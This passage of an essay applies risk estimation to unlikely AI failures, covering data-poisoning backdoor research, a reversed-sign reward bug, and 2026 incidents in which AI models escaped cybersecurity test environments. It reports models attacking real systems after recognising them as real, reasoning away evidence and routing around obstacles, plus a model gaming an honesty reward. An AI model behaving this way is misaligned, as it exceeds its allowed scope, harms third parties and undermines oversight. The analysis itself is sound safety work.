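Fallibility alone doesn't make failure certain. Suppose the chance of a failure is 10 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that. The chance that it ever happens is about 19 per cent. If the annual chance instead stays at 1 per cent, the total chance reaches about 63 per cent within a century and approaches certainty after that. The first premise therefore holds only if the annual risk stops falling at some point, or falls too slowly to keep the total from approaching certainty. The philosophers give reasons to expect this, but don't estimate how low the annual risk can go.

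Their argument can also hold when it is uncertain whether AI will still fail later, if later failures are much worse. Suppose that without a safeguard, AI fails early and kills 10,000 people. With it, AI either never fails or fails later and kills 10 million. The safeguard reduces the expected number of deaths only if it has more than a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing the later failure. If the later failure would kill 20,000, a chance above 50 per cent is enough.

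#### Does an early failure stop the climb?

That calculation assumes that an early failure prevents the later one. A climber who breaks an ankle goes home, but AI companies might carry on after a small failure with their systems intact. If the large failure will happen regardless, preventing the small one still saves 10,000 lives.

Cappelen and colleagues accept this in one of their examples. A terrorist plans to attack a village, then a town, then a city, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village makes the first successful attack larger, but it is obviously the right thing to do. They argue that the future of AI is less certain, and that an early disaster might reduce the chance of a later one. With the figures above, the early disaster would need to reduce that chance by only 0.1 percentage points to outweigh the 10,000 deaths it caused.

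Whether an early failure would help depends partly on how well people learn from it. A reactor of the Chernobyl type had an accident at Leningrad in 1975, which some experts see as a precursor of the later disaster, according to the IAEA's advisers. The accident led to very limited changes at most, and the staff at Chernobyl never learned its causes. By contrast, the American nuclear industry made far-reaching changes after the Three Mile Island accident. An early failure may therefore help, but developers would be risking thousands of lives by allowing one for its lessons. They could study near misses and deliberate tests instead.

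#### Would the later failure be worse?

Other critics want to limit the damage when AI fails. The philosophers do not object to ordinary measures of this kind, such as preparing an antiviral drug. But they warn that a measure may make the time of failure less predictable, which matters if damage grows quickly. If damage equals the square of the number of years before a failure, a failure after exactly 10 years does 100 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely to come after 5 years or 15, the average delay is still 10 years, but the average damage is 125 units.

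They also concede that some safeguards both help prevent a fall and soften one that happens. Fixed handles on the rock would let the climber go higher, but she could grab one as she fell, so she might be better off with them.

The second premise is also hard to apply to Murphyjitsu. The philosophers admit that if damage has a maximum, their reasoning holds only until a failure might reach it. The example of 100 mechanisms assumes that each leads to the same catastrophe. If that catastrophe is human extinction, a later one could hardly be worse, unless we count fates worse than extinction, which the philosophers do mention. Their argument is more troubling for a safeguard that removes small, visible failures and so leads investors and regulators to allow a more powerful system. A developer who adds such a safeguard should also decide in advance what further evidence to require for the next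 system.

### Before adding a safeguard

Judging by these accidents, a team should be suspicious of a safeguard if someone adds it late to a finished design, as at Fermi 1, or if testing it means switching off other protection, as at Chernobyl. The team should also be suspicious if the safeguard shares memory, power or staff with another safeguard, if one person can use it to shut everyone else out, or if someone cites it as a reason to go faster.

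The following check takes an hour or two for a simple patch.

1. Multiply the mechanism's probability by the share of it that the safeguard would remove. This is the most new risk the safeguard may add.
2. Hold a short premortem on the safeguard itself. Consider what happens if it acts when it shouldn't, as well as if it fails to act.
3. List everything it can change and everything it depends on, and ask the people responsible for those parts to look at the list.
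4. Test it where a mistake can't do serious damage. Write down beforehand which conditions will end the test, so that nobody has to decide under pressure.
5. Estimate the new risk. Because the estimate will be rough, accept the safeguard only if the result is well below the limit, perhaps a third of it.
6. Name someone who will review it after a fixed period and who has permission to remove it.

Suppose the team thinks there is a 0.3 per cent chance that swapped labels will cause a catastrophe this year, and a patch would remove 80 per cent of that risk. The patch reduces the overall risk only if it adds less than 0.24 percentage points of its own. One engineer proposes a program that detects a swapped batch and automatically swaps it back. In the premortem, somebody points out that it might reverse a correct batch. If this happens once in 1,000 batches, there is about a 26 per cent chance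 of at least one such error in 300 nightly batches. If one error in 50 then escapes notice and leads to the catastrophe, the program adds about 0.5 points of risk, about twice the limit. A program that only stops the copy and calls a reviewer would flag correct batches just as often, but this would usually cause a day's delay.

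## Three unlikely failures in AI development, checked against events

Swapped labels, the danger in the last example, closely resemble a bug in a real training run from 2019. That bug is one of three failures that once sounded far-fetched but that people can now compare with experiments or events. The others are poisoned training data, which was Shlegeris's own example, and test environments that developers wrongly believed were offline.

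### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning was already a familiar idea when Shlegeris wrote about the terrorist among the labellers in 2021. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) traces descriptions of backdoor attacks to 2017 or earlier. In these attacks, somebody plants examples in the training data so that a model behaves normally until a trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input. In 2023, Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr studied backdoor attacks on human feedback, the kind of data that Shlegeris's labellers produce. By corrupting people's recorded preferences between answers, an attacker could make a language model comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger appeared.

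Large models had seemed fairly safe because researchers usually assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent, and larger models train on more text. The largest model in the 2025 study had 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and trained on 260 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To control 0.1 per cent of that text, an attacker would need about 155,000 poisoned documents of the average length used in the study.

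Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to train a model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each of these documents began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then random gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, it worked on models of every size, even though the largest had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The models still produced normal text when the trigger was absent. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

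A second experiment is closer to Shlegeris's story because it concerns the later stage of training, when developers often use data from outside contractors. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

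Corrupted labels may also do damage outside the subject they cover. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports tests of reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score another model's answers. After training on 1,000 pairs of medical answers labelled to favour the harmful one, one reward model preferred the harmful answer in 97 per cent of legal pairs and 86 per cent of pairs about technology and security, but only 55 per cent of pairs about relationships. Language models trained directly on the same pairs changed less, and those built on one of the two base models still favoured the harmless answer in most pairs.

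#### Possible, but how likely?

In all these experiments the researchers controlled the data. A real attacker would have to get the documents into a company's training set and past its filters, and the backdoor would have to survive the later training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not show that their backdoor would survive this training, and they call earlier findings inconclusive. In a related test, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also mention that adversaries might infiltrate the contractors who supply data, but say that researchers have studied less whether this is feasible.

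The study therefore changes one factor in the chain of probabilities. If a planner had put the chance of an attacker planting enough documents at 1 in 1,000 and now puts it at 1 in 10, the estimate for the whole chain should rise a hundredfold. An estimate that started at 1 in 10 million would still be only 1 in 100,000. The planner should also rewrite the entry so that the terrorist no longer needs a job on the labelling team, because anyone who can publish web pages might plant 250 documents.

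The study doesn't estimate what a safeguard would cost, but its figures suggest that filtering could stop a careless attacker while discarding little good text. The largest training set would contain about 155 million documents if they were all as long as the poisoned ones. A filter that caught 99 per cent of the poison and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest would throw away about 1.5 million good documents and leave two or three bad ones, far fewer than the 100 with which the attack failed. Losing 1 per cent of the text hardly matters, because nobody has to investigate the false alarms. But one filter is not enough against an attacker who adapts. Someone who knew about it could plant 25,000 documents so that 250 got through, or write documents that it would not recognise. Gibberish is also much easier to spot than a subtle bias.

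### A reversed sign in the reward

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes how OpenAI researchers trained a language model to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. People chose the best of four continuations, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and training pushed the language model towards text with a high predicted reward. A penalty for straying too far from ordinary language kept the text readable.

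While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the signs of both the reward and the penalty. Reversing only the reward would usually produce gibberish, they write. The table uses invented numbers to show why reversing the penalty also mattered. The intended score is the reward minus the penalty.

| Text | Reward | Penalty | Intended score | Whole score reversed | Only the reward reversed |
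|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and fluent | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Offensive and fluent | −3 | 1 | −4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gibberish | −3 | 20 | −23 | 23 | −17 |

If the whole score changes sign, gibberish scores highest because the penalty has become a bonus. Reversing the penalty again, as in the last column, makes it a penalty once more, and fluent text that people would hate scores highest. The instructions had told labellers to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening passage.

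The researchers were asleep when this happened and discovered it only after training had finished. They don't describe the damage, which was probably some wasted computing and an unpleasant shift for any labellers rating the output. They suggest that a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets workers stop a production line, could have prevented the failure by letting any labeller halt the training.

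Such a cord would require little more than a button and a rule about who may restart the run. An even simpler fix would be to score one pleasant and one offensive passage before every run and check that the pleasant one scores higher, which would take a few minutes. In their account of the bug, the researchers don't mention whether anyone had thought of a reversed sign beforehand. The HAZOP guide word "reverse" would have suggested it, at least in hindsight.

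The case did little harm, but it supports Murphyjitsu more strongly than that suggests. Most bugs make a system work badly, but the researchers call this one remarkable because it made the system very good at producing the worst possible output. No person or model was trying to do harm, so a single check would have removed nearly all the risk from this mechanism.

By 2026, developers had built automatic versions of the cord. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI introduced monitoring tools that alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a problem that people noticed during training. In February 2026, the company's model Mythos Preview began addressing notes to an imaginary "reviewer" and added excessive disclaimers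 to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier version and lost three days of training. The reward had the right sign but measured the wrong thing, so comparing a good passage with a bad one might not have revealed the fault.

### Test environments connected to the internet

AI companies test whether their models could help criminals break into computers. In one common test, the model has to find information hidden in a simulated network. The test may seem safe because the companies and data in it are fictional.

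In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. In six of them, a version of its model Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The runs used environments belonging to Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

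The most serious case accounts for four of the six runs. A fictional target had the same name as a real website, and after failing to reach the fictional target, the model broke into the real website and obtained several hundred rows of data. In the second case, a model published a harmful software package that 15 real systems ran, including one at a security company. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

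Other companies that used Irregular soon reported breaches too. OpenAI (2026) described one on 4 August, separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Meta confirmed another the next day, blaming a "misconfiguration by Irregular" in a statement that Willison (2026) quotes. Google confirmed three in September, after a newspaper reported them, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms*.

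| Company | Public confirmation | Real systems entered | Did the model stop on realising they were real? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations | One of three models did |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One website | Not reported |
| Meta | 5 August | One company | Not reported |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies | Yes, according to Google |

The companies have not named the victims. The table lists eight in total, but the true number is probably smaller, because Irregular says several customers' models attacked the same real website. Little is known about the Meta case. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* cites an unnamed source who said the model changed the other company's internal systems. Meta would not give further details, according to a WUWM radio report (2026).

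#### One contractor and several faults

Irregular was a common cause of these breaches, since four competing companies relied on it as a contractor and its environments shared a fault. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* goes further, attributing the public disclosures to one issue in "a single evaluation scenario", the one with the shared name. That doesn't fit Anthropic's account, in which the three cases involved three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected similarly in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, saying that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident.

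The distinction affects which safeguard to choose. Changing the fictional name would have prevented the attacks on that website but not the publication of the harmful package. Closing the internet connection would have prevented both.

Better work by Irregular would not have prevented every breach that summer. ComplexDiscovery notes that the company was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face, which began in OpenAI's own environment. In another case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave models internet access to make the test realistic. It found 19 events in which models went beyond the test's limits, and OpenAI says two involved its model.

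People had already thought of some of the faults behind the Irregular breaches. Irregular normally checks that a fictional name doesn't belong to a real company or website, but its check missed an obscure one. The environments were also supposed to have no internet access. The most serious case required both faults and a model that could not reach its target and started looking elsewhere. A planner could have listed both faults and still not seen how they would combine.

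The problem was also harder to notice because it was rare. Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, and Irregular says the incidents usually began late in a simulation, often after hundreds of steps. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of such runs, after they finished. If it had reviewed one run in ten, it would have had a 47 per cent chance of including at least one of the six, and the reviewer would still have had to recognise it. But with so many runs, a breach was likely even at that rate. If the runs were independent, the chance of no breach would be only about 1 in 400. Four of the six shared a scenario, so the true chance was probably somewhat higher.

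#### Accident or pursuit of a goal?

Closing the connection removes most of the risk if the set-up caused the breaches by accident. But if the models were looking for a way around their limits, they may look for another route once that one is closed, as in the argument about adversaries in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*.

The companies mostly preferred the first explanation. In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and that it had seen no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal. Google said its models' behaviour was not misalignment. By the end of August, Anthropic had added two alignment problems to its explanation. One was motivated reasoning, since the models may have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

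The details support this later view. In all four runs against the website, the model eventually recognised that the target was real but never stopped for that reason. The model that published the software package reasoned early on that doing so would be wrong on the real internet. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. It also worked hard to get round obstacles. Publishing the package required an email account, which required a phone number. The model tried and failed to obtain money for a number, then found an email provider that would accept it without one.

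A model that behaves like this searches for ways past whatever blocks its task, though it has no plan of its own against the developer. Both arguments therefore apply. The open connection was an unlikely mechanism that a patch could remove. The models' behavior after they found it is a reason to build barriers, because a persistent model may find a different gap next time. At Hugging Face, OpenAI's models had exploited a previously unknown flaw to escape an environment meant to be sealed.

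Faults in training may also make a model more persistent. Anthropic deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. Anthropic suspects that similar flaws in its ordinary training contributed to the July incidents. If so, a set-up error was one source of the goal-seeking. This hypothesis comes from the company whose models are in question, which says it is planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

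#### What prevention and response cost

The most direct safeguard would have been to test every possible route to the internet before the runs began. That would probably have taken hours rather than weeks, though none of the companies gives a figure. But Irregular usually had only 48 to 72 hours for each evaluation.

Monitoring the models' behaviour is harder, because in this kind of test a model is supposed to attack things. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the 141,006 runs would have raised about 1,400 false alarms, along with at most six real ones. Testing the connection avoids this problem because it examines the environment instead of the model. But it would not have helped the AI Security Institute, which had left the connection open on purpose.

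Changing the wording would have taken very little effort. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The old sentence was false, and it gave the models a reason to treat everything they found as part of the exercise.

The response was much more disruptive. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, and those run by outside partners had resumed by 31 August. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and kept some closed for longer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its test environments. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to a statement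 in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Its reasons included the growing abilities of its own models as well as the breaches at Irregular.

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It says this effort began in early April, before anyone had discovered the incidents, so the work should not be counted as part of the response, though news reports mention the two together. Product teams also stopped developing most new features, and most teams had finished the security work by early summer. If the engineers spent an average of ten weeks on it, that would be 1,500 weeks of work. Anthropic says the effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

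Critics of broad security programmes could cite this as evidence for checking a list of specific mechanisms. If a hundred checks took a day each, 150 engineers could in theory finish them in a day. But that comparison relies on hindsight, because Anthropic would have needed the right mechanism on its list. The programme may also have prevented other incidents that nobody will hear about.

### How much three cases can show

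This section covers these three mechanisms because later experiments or events supported them, and it leaves out mechanisms that people worried about but that never occurred. If people in 2019 could have listed 100 equally odd ways for AI development to go wrong, and only these three were later supported, that would be 3 per cent of the list. If they could have listed 3,000, it would be 0.1 per cent. The three accounts would be the same in either case, so they can't be used to estimate how often such unlikely worries turn out to be right.

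Researchers have shown that poisoning can work under conditions they set themselves, the reversed sign spoiled one training run, and the open connections led to real but limited breaches. None of these was a catastrophe of the kind Shlegeris had in mind. To estimate the chance of one, a planner would also need to know how often each kind of small failure leads to a large one, which three cases can't show.

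Missing reports bias the sample the other way. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google saw no need to announce its cases because its safety checks had worked as intended. There may be other failures that nobody has detected or disclosed.

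The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says that the first two companies' disclosures, made within nine days, don't establish an industry pattern but do show that the risk is no longer hypothetical. Similarly, these three cases are good evidence that a mechanism can sound silly and still deserve a probability estimate, but they don't show that the estimate should be high.

A fairer test would start with a dated list. Shlegeris named only one of his 100 scenarios, so nobody can check how many of the others have come up. A team could write down 100 mechanisms today, describe a small, observable version of each, and estimate how likely each is to occur within a year. If the estimates average 1 per cent, the team should expect about one to occur. The team would learn little from seeing none. If the estimates were right and the mechanisms independent, the chance of seeing five or more would be only about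 0.3 per cent, so a team that saw that many should suspect either that its estimates are too low or that several of the mechanisms share a cause.
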